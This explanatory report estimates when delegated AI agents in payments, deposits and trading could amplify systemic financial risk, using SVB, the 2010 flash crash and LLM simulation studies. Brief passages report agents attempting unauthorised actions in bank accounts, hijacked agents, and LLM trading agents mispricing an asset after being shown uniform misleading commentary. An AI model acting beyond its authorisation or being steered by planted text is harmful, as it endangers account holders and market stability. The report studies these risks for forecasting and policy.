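# Forecasting When AI Agents Will Be Used Widely Enough to Change Systemic Financial Risk

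## What AI agents in finance do, and what makes a risk systemic

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, with outside tools or accounts. Payment firms, brokers and banks have begun to let agents pay for goods, prepare transfers and place trades, and some of their customers now use their own agents. Central banks warn that widespread use of agents could speed up bank runs, strain payment systems and make markets move together.

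A saver with £30,000 in an easy-access account might tell an AI tool to keep the cash wherever it earns most and to leave any bank that looks weak. If the tool only lists the morning's best rates and summarises news about the saver's bank, it is an assistant. The saver still has to move the money, and more often than not doesn't. A more capable tool might open an application at a bank with a better rate, fill in the transfer and wait for the saver to approve it on their phone. A tool with standing authority over the account could check rates and news every hour and move the money while the saver sleeps. This last tool is a delegated agent, an AI agent that can move money or trade for a person or firm without approval of each action.

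The difference is large for the saver's bank. An assistant leaves depositors' habits in place, and those habits keep a lot of money where it is. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimates that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. An approval step still needs a person who is awake, reachable and willing. A delegated agent can move money without the depositor having to change habits or approve each transfer.

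Like AI agents, plain automation can move money without anyone approving each payment, and standing orders have done so for decades. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) distinguishes agents, which pursue a goal within a mandate, choose the steps themselves and react to new information, from rule-based systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Agents that run on language models make probabilistic choices, so identical requests may have different results. Mills notes that firms increasingly apply the label "agentic" to older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy, which is a reason for caution with any vendor's adoption figures.

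### A scale of autonomy

Mills sorts AI systems into five levels by what the person still has to do, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The table applies these levels to a saver.

| Level | The person's role | What the software does | The saver's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand, for example by summarising product terms | Explains the terms of the current account |
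| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings rates while the saver narrows the list |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for guidance | Proposes a switch and asks how much cash to keep back |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, but the person signs off key steps | Fills in the transfer and waits for the tap |
| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance, and keeps a log | Moves the money overnight; the saver reads the log |

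Delegated agents begin at level 5. Mills does not expect every use to reach that level, and thinks full autonomy would fit poorly with current UK regulation and public preferences. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less clear in practice, because someone who routinely approves an agent's actions without reading them exercises no real oversight. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check or trust the output too readily. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has gone further, saying that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", as FStech reported in *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

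Demand falls as the AI gets more autonomy. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% would use AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts alone on pre-set instructions or goals. Most respondents had never seen such a product, and people agree to hypothetical products more readily than they hand over control of an account.

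### Where trading, paying and moving deposits sit now

Trading has reached level 5 for some retail customers. The US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which carry out trading strategies using criteria the customer has set. Professional investors look more cautious, at least in Europe. In a policy note that draws on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cite evidence from the EU's markets regulator that asset managers use AI mainly to support human decisions. High-speed trading programs that follow fixed rules have run without human approval for years, but this report does not count them as AI agents.

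Payments fall at different points on the scale. At the low end, the user gives an explicit order and sets the amount and payment method, and the agent only submits it. At the high end, the Bundesbank describes an agent that chooses the payment method, timing and settlement route, and pays without asking again. The Bundesbank expects limits in practice, such as a cap on amounts or a list of permitted payment methods, much like a direct debit mandate. Robinhood already lets customers' agents spend by credit card. Most other retail uses were still in tests or early trials in September 2026, usually as the last step of a shopping service. Here, "agent payment" means only a payment that a delegated agent starts. If an AI tool finds a product and the customer presses "pay", that is not an agent payment, even if a company's press release counts it as one.

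The use of AI agents to manage deposits lags behind their other uses in finance. Mills gives preparing a transfer as an example of level 4, and treats agents that switch accounts or reallocate savings by themselves as a later stage. Limited access to accounts seems to be a large part of the reason. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that some financial institutions restrict third-party automated access to customer accounts. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, American Banker, 2026) points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia.

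Large banks have found AI agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts, according to a Hong Kong newspaper's account of a November 2026 speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve (信報財經新聞, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026)). The newspaper does not specify whose authorisation was missing. The agents could be thieves' software or customers' own agents that the banks refuse to recognise, and these two possibilities have quite different implications for a forecast of adoption.

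The picture is similar inside financial firms. The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about agents in their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter reports that 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can use several kinds. They measure how many firms use agents rather than how much money the agents handle, so they are consistent with the official view that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions.

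### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. An agent that sends one saver's £30,000 to a fraudster causes a loss, but not a systemic one. Even a hundred thousand such errors, scattered over a year and across many banks, would probably not threaten the system, though they would be a consumer protection scandal. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) describes the aim of policy as a system "able to absorb rather than amplify shocks". A usable test is therefore whether agents make the system amplify a shock that it would otherwise have absorbed.

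Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources. The first, liquidity mismatch, is basic to banking, because banks owe depositors money on demand and hold loans that take years to repay. The others are common exposures, where many institutions face the same risk; interconnectedness; lack of substitutes for a critical service; and leverage, the heavy use of debt, which magnifies losses. AI creates none of these, but Cecchetti and colleagues argue that features of AI, such as its speed and the reliance of many firms on a few similar models, can make each of them worse.

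The number of people who use agents is a poor guide to systemic risk, partly because it doesn't show how much money the agents control. A million savers whose agents control £2,000 each can move £2bn between them, while five hundred company treasurers whose agents control £20m each can move £10bn. Most adoption surveys would pick up only the savers.

Simultaneous behaviour matters at least as much, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that *N* agents hold equal balances at a bank, that each has a probability *p* of moving its balance on a given day, and that *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The share of the money that leaves averages *p*, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a day strays from the average, is

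√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*N*)] ).

With a million agents, *p* at 1% and no correlation, the standard deviation is about 0.01 percentage points, so the bank can plan for 1% of the money to leave each day and be almost exactly right. If the correlation *ρ* rises to 0.05, the standard deviation becomes about 2.2 percentage points, more than two hundred times as large. Adding another million agents barely changes it, because beyond a modest number of agents the volatility depends almost entirely on how similarly they act.

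Agents could act alike for several reasons. Cecchetti and colleagues stress that if many firms build on the same few foundation models, their reactions to a shock will tend to match. But agents given the saver's instruction would act alike even if each ran on a different model, because only one bank pays the best rate on a given morning and news that a bank looks weak reaches all the agents at once. For this reason, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks harm could arise even where each agent works as intended, Business Quarter reports.

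Connections between institutions and a lack of substitutes determine how far a disruption spreads. In 2008 the insurer AIG had ties across the financial system that its counterparties mostly could not see, and they rushed to close their positions once it ran into difficulty. Payment systems are the standard example of a service with few substitutes, since shops and employers cannot easily switch on the day one stops working. A group of AI agents is systemically relevant when it is large or connected enough that its failure or collective behaviour could cause or worsen such a disruption. A few hundred agents that manage cash for large companies and all run on one provider's model might qualify, while two million agents trading small hobby accounts may not.

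### Payment rails, tokens and deposit insurance

What AI agents can do with money depends on the payment systems they can use. Instant payment systems, such as FedNow in the United States, Pix in Brazil and UPI in India, move money between bank accounts in seconds at any hour. They let the saver's agent complete a transfer at three in the morning, when the money might otherwise stay at the bank for some hours longer, until the next working day.

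An account-access API is a software interface that lets outside programs read a bank account or start payments from it. The regulated versions are called open banking. Without an API, an agent has to log in with the customer's password and use the bank's website as a person would. This method breaks easily, and the bank can block it.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value against a currency, usually the US dollar. The issuer holds reserves to back the tokens. Stablecoins are transferred on blockchains, so an agent can hold them and send them at any hour without its own bank account.

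Deposit insurance repays depositors when a bank fails, up to a limit of £120,000 per person per bank in the United Kingdom since December 2025 and $250,000 in the United States. Money above the limit is called an uninsured deposit, and its owners have the most reason to withdraw it early. A saver with £30,000 has almost no reason to. But an agent that literally follows an instruction to leave any bank that looks weak will withdraw insured money too, even though it was never in danger.

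### The official bodies

A few institutions will make most of the judgements about whether AI agents have become a systemic risk, and their powers differ. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, chiefly from the G20 economies. It can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. In June 2026 it called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026), and it has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, mostly contributes research and experiments. Its Innovation Hub is working with the Bank of England on Project Logos, which studies AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

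The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has more direct power. Its job is to identify, monitor and act on systemic risks, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and it can give binding directions to UK regulators. It has already asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

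The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assesses the risk as a supervisor of large banks and also runs FedNow, an instant payment system. Barr is probably its most active speaker on AI. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) said it was his fourth speech in a year devoted exclusively to AI. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks and publishes a regular review of threats to financial stability.

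### Risks that do not depend on agent adoption

The November 2026 edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) covers AI adoption in a special feature, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). It covers the link between AI and cybersecurity in another special feature, and the debt financing of AI in a box. A forecaster should also treat these three topics separately.

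An AI-enabled cyberattack could cause a systemic event even if no saver delegated any money to an AI agent. Frontier models help attackers find and exploit software flaws and cut the time for defensive patching from weeks to hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's watchdog for such risks. Debt-financed AI investment could also cause a systemic event, since AI firms are taking on more debt while circular financing, according to the ECB, makes the real demand for their products hard to gauge. Neither risk belongs in a forecast of agent adoption, so a headline that an authority now sees AI as a systemic risk can't be used as evidence for that forecast until we know which of these risks the authority meant.

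Hijacked agents are hard to classify. If attackers took over thousands of agents and emptied the accounts behind them, the method would be a cyberattack, but the size of the loss would depend on how many people had delegated to agents and how much money those agents could reach. For an adoption forecast, it seems best to count the agents and the money they control, and to leave the likelihood of an attack to cyber risk forecasters.

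## How agents could speed up deposit withdrawals and strain payment systems

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr argued that AI agents could speed up bank runs. Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could spot a better rate or a sign of instability at once and move the money on its own. Runs might then "unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual cash management or for regulators to step in. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes the passage and adds that large banks had already found agents in retail accounts and could not verify the agents' authenticity or the customers' consent.

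Others had made the argument earlier and more strongly. In December 2025, the economist Simon Johnson told a US House subcommittee that deposits would leave in "seconds, not minutes" once AI spotted a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. Neither "minutes" nor "seconds" comes from a measurement. A better way to judge the claim is to look at how long each step of a withdrawal takes.

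### From a warning sign to a transfer

Suppose the finance chief of a small software company keeps $20m of the company's money at one bank, nearly all of it uninsured. One evening the bank announces a large loss.

Before a company withdraws its deposits from a troubled bank, it has to notice the trouble. A person may hear about it the next morning from a colleague or an investor, while an agent that reads announcements and share prices all day would pick it up in seconds. The company then has to compare the bank with others and decide whether the news is bad enough to leave, which might take a worried board several hours and an agent perhaps a minute. If the company has only one bank account, even an agent has to wait to move the money, because opening a new business account requires identity checks that often take days. The company can avoid that wait by setting up a second bank account,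 a money market fund account or a stablecoin wallet beforehand. An instant payment system can then deliver the money in seconds at any hour, within the size limits that banks and operators set. Larger sums mostly go through wire systems, which still close at weekends.

Agents save depositors time on noticing trouble at a bank, deciding to withdraw and moving their money, but almost none on opening a new account. The speed of a run therefore depends a good deal on how many depositors already have an account elsewhere.

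Speed matters to depositors because a bank pays withdrawals in the order they arrive. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100m and has £15m in cash and £90m in loans. If everyone waits, borrowers repay the loans and the bank can pay everybody. If everyone leaves today, the bank has to sell the loans in a hurry and might get only 80p in the pound. That raises £72m, which with the cash makes £87m, so the last £13m of deposits goes unpaid. It therefore makes sense for each depositor to do what the others do, even if that means running on a bank that was sound to begin with. Economists have modelled runs this way since Diamond and Dybvig's work in 1983. A depositor whose agent reacts within seconds has a better chance of being near the front of the queue, which gives other depositors a reason to use one too.

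For now, the hurdles and inertia that Crosman describes make a sweep of consumers' deposits unlikely because they limit how many depositors will hand over control to agents. But they don't determine what would happen among those who do.

### Dearer deposits in ordinary times

Agents would usually move deposits to earn better rates, not because customers feared their bank would fail, but the cost to banks could still be large. Suppose a bank pays 1% on £10bn of savings while its best rival pays 4%. If customers delegated a fifth of that money to agents, the agents could move £2bn to the rival. The bank could offer 4% to those customers alone, which would cost an extra £60m a year. If it could not identify them, or a regulator objected to its treating loyal customers worse, it would have to pay everyone 4%, at an extra cost of £300m a year. It could instead let some of the money go and borrow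 to replace it, probably at close to the market rate.

Phones and websites have already sped up withdrawals somewhat. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2023), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, found that when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, deposits leave faster and become more expensive at banks with a digital platform. Depositors at those banks still had to move their money themselves. Agents would remove most of that effort, so the effect would presumably be stronger.

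The difference between yield-chasing and a run matters for a forecast. Depositors chasing yield move their money to another bank, usually over weeks, and the bank losing deposits can stop the outflow by raising its savings rate. In a run, a higher rate may not help, and a sudden increase could even look like a sign of distress. An agent told both to earn the most and to avoid weak banks would have to decide whether the higher rate was an opportunity or a warning.

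However, it makes a later run more likely. Banks lend for years at fixed rates partly because they expect cheap deposits to stay when market rates rise. When rates rise, the long loans and bonds lose value, and the cheap deposits make up for the loss. If agents move those deposits elsewhere at that point, or force the bank to pay the full market rate, the bank has nothing to offset its losses, and depositors have good reason to worry about it.

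### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is the natural benchmark for withdrawals sped up by AI agents, because it was extremely fast without them. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and had put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn on Thursday, and management expected them to withdraw another $100bn on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. California's regulator closed the bank that Friday, less than two days after the announcement.

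The bank reported about $175bn of deposits at the end of 2022, about 94% of them uninsured. Thursday's outflow was about 23% of the year-end total, or roughly a quarter of the deposits left by March, because deposits had already been shrinking. Friday's expected withdrawals would have brought the two-day outflow to about 80% of the year-end total.

The run on First Republic, another Californian bank, was slower. Depositors withdrew more than $100bn, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*, but the bank did not fail until 1 May. It had borrowed heavily and received $30bn in deposits from eleven larger banks. This help gave the authorities about seven weeks to respond, compared with a day and a half at Silicon Valley Bank.

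Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used data on payments between banks to look for other runs in March 2023. They found that 22 banks had runs, and two of them failed. A small number of large depositors drove these runs. The 22 banks tended to be weak, but many banks with equally weak balance sheets had no run.

That last finding bears on a common reply to Barr, that agents might reduce panic. A well-built agent would ignore gossip, read the bank's accounts and check whether its owner's money was insured. In 2023 frightened messages spread quickly among investors and founders who knew each other, and careful agents might have prevented some of that panic. But if many weak banks escaped a run because their depositors never checked the banks' finances, agents that check every bank every hour could start runs that human depositors would not have. Better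 information protects sound banks from rumours and exposes weak ones, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

### How much delegation a run would need

A rough estimate of how much money agents must control to cause a run of that size takes one multiplication. Let *u* be the uninsured share of a bank's deposits, *d* the share of that money under the control of delegated agents, and *a* the share of the delegated money that leaves on the day. Then

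one-day outflow = *u* × *d* × *a*.

At a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, *u* is 94%. If 80% of the delegated money leaves, the bank loses 25% of its deposits in one day when *d* is 0.25 ÷ (0.94 × 0.80), or about 33%. At a bank where only 30% of deposits are uninsured, the same withdrawal rate causes a loss of at most 24%, even if every uninsured depositor has an agent, so agents alone could not cause a 25% loss. If all of the delegated money left instead, a *d* of 83% would be enough.

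The 80% figure is an assumption, made more plausible by the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where uninsured depositors without agents were on course to withdraw about 85% of their money in two days. The formula also assumes that agents can move whole balances within the day and that insured money stays in the bank.

The assumption about insured money is the weakest. The best argument against runs by consumers' agents is that insured savers have no reason to run, but that argument fails if the agents ignore insurance. The table shows how much difference ignoring insurance makes. In every row, 80% of the delegated uninsured money leaves.

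| Uninsured share of deposits | Share of delegated insured money that also leaves | Delegation needed for a 25% loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | None | 33% |
| 60% | None | 52% |
| 30% | None | Not possible (24% at most) |
| 30% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 80% | 31% |

If savers' agents are careless, for example by moving money without checking the insurance limit, a bank full of insured savers would be about as exposed to a run as Silicon Valley Bank would be with careful agents. A default setting in a popular app, such as whether the agent checks that limit, could matter as much as the number of people who use the app.

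People would also be withdrawing by hand. If *h* is the share of undelegated uninsured money that leaves on the day, agents add *u* × *d* × (*a* − *h*) to the outflow. On 9 March 2023, *h* was about 27%. With those figures, every ten percentage points of delegation adds about five points to the first day's loss of deposits, so a run that took 25% of deposits without agents would take 30% with a tenth of the uninsured money delegated. Over two days *h* was heading for 85%, and agents would have added nothing. Agents mostly bring the loss forward at a bank whose depositors are large, nervous and well connected, but they could increase the total loss at banks whose uninsured depositors are slow or inattentive.

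The forecast's *d* has to describe uninsured money, much of which belongs to companies. Even if consumer savings agents spread rapidly, *d* could stay close to zero at the banks most exposed to a run, but a few popular products for company treasurers could raise it quickly.

### What the liquidity rules allow for

Under the liquidity coverage ratio, part of the international Basel rules that most large banks follow, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The rules set the share of each kind of deposit that a bank must assume it would lose in those 30 days. The share is generally 5% for stable, insured household deposits and at least 10% for less stable household deposits, which include most uninsured ones. For companies' uninsured deposits beyond what they need for day-to-day operations, it is 40%.

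For a bank with only household deposits, 30% of them uninsured, these rates imply a loss of about 6.5% of deposits in 30 days. By the formula above, agents would cause the same loss in one day if they controlled 27% of the uninsured money. A bank with Silicon Valley Bank's mix of deposits would have to plan for a loss of about 39% over the month, assuming all the deposits came from companies and none were operational. Silicon Valley Bank itself, which was not subject to the full rule, lost more than half that share on the first day and expected its total losses to pass 39% on the second.

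Many banks hold more liquid assets than the minimum, so an outflow above the assumed rate would not by itself cause them to fail. But the Committee chose the rates to fit how depositors had behaved in past crises, when they had to notice the trouble and make the transfer themselves. If agents become common among uninsured depositors, supervisors will need to revise the rates, and perhaps the 30-day period as well.

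### Language models as depositors

The share of agents that would act at once has the least real-world evidence of any part of the formula, so researchers have turned to simulations. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated 15 language-model depositors at one bank over 12 rounds. In each round, each depositor saw its own position and the state of the bank one round earlier, then gave a probability that it would withdraw, which the simulation used to draw its action at random. The bank paid first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It failed if it could not meet a withdrawal or if its remaining assets no longer covered what it owed. The depositors could not communicate and were not told to cause trouble, and the bank would have survived if they had all kept their money there.

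Fu and colleagues tested seven models from six families, running each five times, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). It failed every time with four of the models but survived 8 of the 15 runs with the other three, so the choice of model evidently matters a good deal.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues set the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail, and all 15 depositors in each trial used the same model. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents are more likely to withdraw than people. Its rules, as described, also don't include deposit insurance or central bank lending. The experiment does show that an agent can join a run without believing a false rumour if it fears that others will withdraw first, and the models often withdrew for that reason.

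Fu and colleagues also tried three ways to stop the runs. The most effective for the bank was letting depositors form a coalition whose members could leave only after giving notice, which cut the failure rate to 26% and the average withdrawal rate from 54% to 18%. Across all the financial settings they tested, paying participants to commit drew only about half as many early commitments as the two unpaid schemes did. Success depended on many participants committing early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. A real bank wanting the same protection would need notice accounts or fixed terms in place well before any trouble.

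*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses a language model to stand in for human depositors in a simulation of how fear spreads. The model chose from a fixed set of actions and briefly explained each choice. The researchers compared its choices with results from a laboratory coordination experiment and found that attempts to tune the model made its behaviour less realistic. If models not tuned for banking behave roughly as people do, real agents might withdraw deposits as readily as nervous people and move the money much faster. That is a guess based on simulated depositors, and an agent built to manage a company's cash would presumably have better instructions.

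### Slowing a run down

Banks and regulators have several ways to slow withdrawals by agents, but each has a drawback. Charles reports that Barr wants strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do and explicit consent for specific actions. Requiring a person to approve each transfer would slow withdrawals, but the software would no longer be a delegated agent, so the rule would hold back the adoption that forecasters are trying to predict.

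If depositors expect a bank to delay withdrawals in a crisis, they have a reason to withdraw their money before one starts. In March 2020, investors left US money market funds faster as the funds came closer to the point at which managers could restrict withdrawals. Agents that check the terms every hour would easily find such a trigger. A delay that always applies avoids this problem but is less convenient for customers.

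Faster central bank lending addresses the cause more directly. The bank in the earlier example failed only because it had to sell £90m of loans for £72m. If the central bank had lent it £85m against those loans, it could have paid every depositor and nobody would have needed to run. But a bank has to get its collateral to the central bank in time. Silicon Valley Bank had placed little with the Federal Reserve in advance and could not move the rest quickly enough on 9 March. No bank could do so in a run that lasted minutes. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed that banks place enough collateral with the central bank beforehand to cover all their deposits and short-term debts. Under this system, handling even a very fast run would depend mostly on whether the central bank's computers could keep up. The system would not help a bank whose assets are worth less than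 it owes, and fast agents would still withdraw that bank's deposits.

### Payments that leave at the same moment

Agents could also strain payment systems when no bank is in trouble. Banks settle large payments to each other one at a time, across accounts they hold at the central bank. A bank must have money in its account when a payment leaves, and much of that money comes from payments that arrived earlier in the day. A bank that sends £6bn and receives £6bn, both spread evenly over 12 hours, needs very little cash of its own. If agents start a tenth of its outgoing payments by value, and all of them pay in the first minute, the bank has to find £600m at once and gets it back gradually over the day, even though its daily totals haven't changed.

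iNews24's *AI 동시 결제에 금융망 과부하 우려* (2026) reports a warning of this kind from South Korea's Financial Security Institute. If many agents react to the same condition, the institute said, payments could bunch at certain times, overload the system that processes them and raise the need for funds all at once. A price cut or a payment deadline might be enough. The institute put this forward as a possibility, and noted that in most current services the AI finds the product and the user still approves the payment.

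If customers of two banks pay each other at the same moment, the payments largely offset each other, and neither bank needs much extra cash. Banks run short when payments go one way, for instance when customers of many banks all buy from one seller or move money into the same stablecoin. A bank can't easily borrow from other banks at three on a Sunday morning, so one that offers instant payments has to keep enough cash ready in advance. A very large number of tiny payments could also strain processing capacity without moving much money.

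Purchases by shoppers' agents would have to grow enormously to matter compared with the payments that banks and large companies make. The Bundesbank says agent payments have a low market share so far. It also sees uses for agents at institutions, where they could plan, bundle and submit payments and manage a bank's cash. A few of these agents could control very large sums, and they might reduce the need for cash by timing payments better.

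In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested a ChatGPT reasoning model as a bank's cash manager in a simulated system for large payments. Faced with sudden cash shortages and payments that competed for priority, the model had to decide how much money to hold back, which payments to send first and how much delay to accept to conserve cash. Without special training, it closely followed careful cash managers' practices, keeping a reserve while limiting delays. It only made recommendations, so it would rank well below a delegated agent on Mills's scale. The few stylised scenarios were also much easier than a working day at a bank.

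The experiment covered one cash manager, but the risk to the system comes from many. A careful manager who is short of cash waits for incoming payments before sending its own. If every bank's agent does the same, each waits for money that the others are holding back, and payments stall across the system even though no agent has made a mistake. Human managers face this problem too, but they can call each other to resolve it. Operators already use tools to break such deadlocks, including algorithms that match offsetting payments and rules that a bank must send a certain share of its payments by a certain hour. Those rules would also apply to a bank's agent. For shoppers' and savers' agents, the Korean institute proposes that a person approve large or risky payments. This would also help spread the payments out, since people would approve them at different times.

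## How trading agents and shared AI providers could amplify shocks

A badly timed payment leaves a bank short of cash for a few hours, but a badly timed sale can do wider harm because it lowers the asset's price for everyone else who holds it. Breeden argued at the ECB's forum in Sintra that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under strain, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

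Suppose a large chipmaker cuts its sales forecast, and the trading agents of a hundred funds read the announcement within the same few seconds. If most of them run on a handful of models and draw on the same news services, many will interpret it the same way, perhaps as a sign that demand is weakening across the industry, and will sell chip shares at the same time. As prices drop, agents with orders to limit losses to 5% sell too, and so do agents that follow trends. Banks that lent against the shares ask for more collateral, and some borrowers sell shares to raise it. Each wave of sales lowers prices again, until enough buyers decide that the shares are cheap.

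Economists mostly use "herding" for investors who ignore what they know and copy others. Regulators often use it more loosely, for any crowd that trades the same way at once, even if the investors never look at each other and only read the same news. The first wave of chip sellers herds only in the loose sense.

### Ten funds and ten models

Suppose ten funds can each sell £1bn of chip shares at short notice, and each fund's agent has a one-in-ten chance of deciding to sell on a day of bad news. Whatever models the agents use, the funds will sell an average of £1bn in total on such days. But the more closely the agents' decisions match, the more often all ten funds will sell at once.

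Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They put questions built around common misconceptions to four families of small open models and compared the errors. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. For *N* agents with correlation *ρ*, they calculate the equivalent number of independent agents as

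*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The table applies their correlations to the ten funds. Its last column assumes a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no choices.

| How the ten funds decide | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent funds | Chance that all ten sell on a bad-news day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| With ten different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | About 1 in 160 |
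| With one shared model | 0.68 | 1.4 | About 1 in 30 |

A joint sale is less than a fifth as likely with ten models as with one, but still far more likely than if the decisions were independent. Quiz errors are a rough stand-in for decisions to sell, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to the way developers train models. Tuning a model on examples of preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version of it.

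Buying from different developers may help less than the table suggests. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. In the part of their trading that this gap did not explain, more capable pairs of models were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The result is tentative because seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs. If it holds, funds that all upgrade to the best models on sale will trade more alike even if they choose different suppliers.

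Borrowing can make prices fall further after a joint sale. Say the ten funds sell £10bn of shares in an hour and the price falls 2%. Other investors hold £100bn of the same shares, bought with £20bn of their own money and £80bn of loans, the most their lenders allow. The fall costs them £2bn and leaves them with £18bn of their own. Their lenders let them hold shares worth up to five times that, or £90bn, but their shares are now worth £98bn, so they have to sell £8bn. If these sales move the price at the same rate, it falls another 1.6%, which forces a further £5.8bn of sales. By the time the forced selling ends, the price is down about 6.5%. It would have fallen about 2.5% if the investors had borrowed up to a limit of half the shares' value, and 2% if they had borrowed nothing.

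This calculation does not depend on how much the investors trade on an ordinary day. A market-making program constantly offers to buy and sell, so it may account for a large share of daily volume and hold almost nothing by evening. A fund with heavy debts may trade once a month and still have to sell in a hurry. Agents' share of trading is therefore a weak indicator unless a forecaster also knows how much borrowed money they trade with and how similar they are.

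### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated selling has triggered more selling before, without AI agents. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2.32pm a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1bn, to protect against further falls. A joint inquiry by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission found that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

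High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began reselling them, largely to each other. This raised trading volume, and because the program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard then stopped futures trading for five seconds, and the futures price soon began to recover. The program finished its order in about 20 minutes, whereas the same group had once taken more than five hours to trade the same number of contracts.

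The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many automated firms that normally stand ready to buy had paused their systems because of the sudden price moves, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to US charges that included placing large fake orders on the day of the crash. The regulators' 2010 account did not cover his trading, and economists still disagree about how much it contributed.

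In the inquiry's account, a clumsy order turned into a crash because the usual buyers withdrew at the same time, each for sensible reasons, and no program had to malfunction. A forecast about trading agents therefore needs to cover when agents would stop buying as well as when they would sell.

### Agents in simulated markets

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how AI agents would affect a crash the size of the one in 2010. They recorded how three recent language models traded a single position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, without any attack on the agents.

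Agents can also steady a market if the information they share is good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, which could see an imperfect estimate of the true value. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. They then showed every agent the same comments, which all claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When agents were the only traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what it was with only random traders. Models that had always traded in the right direction when the comments were neutral now did so between 42% and 68% of the time.

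That was a harsh test, because real commentary is rarely unanimous and a trader who saw the mistake could profit by betting against it. But it suggests that a forecaster can't decide in advance whether more agents will increase or reduce stability.

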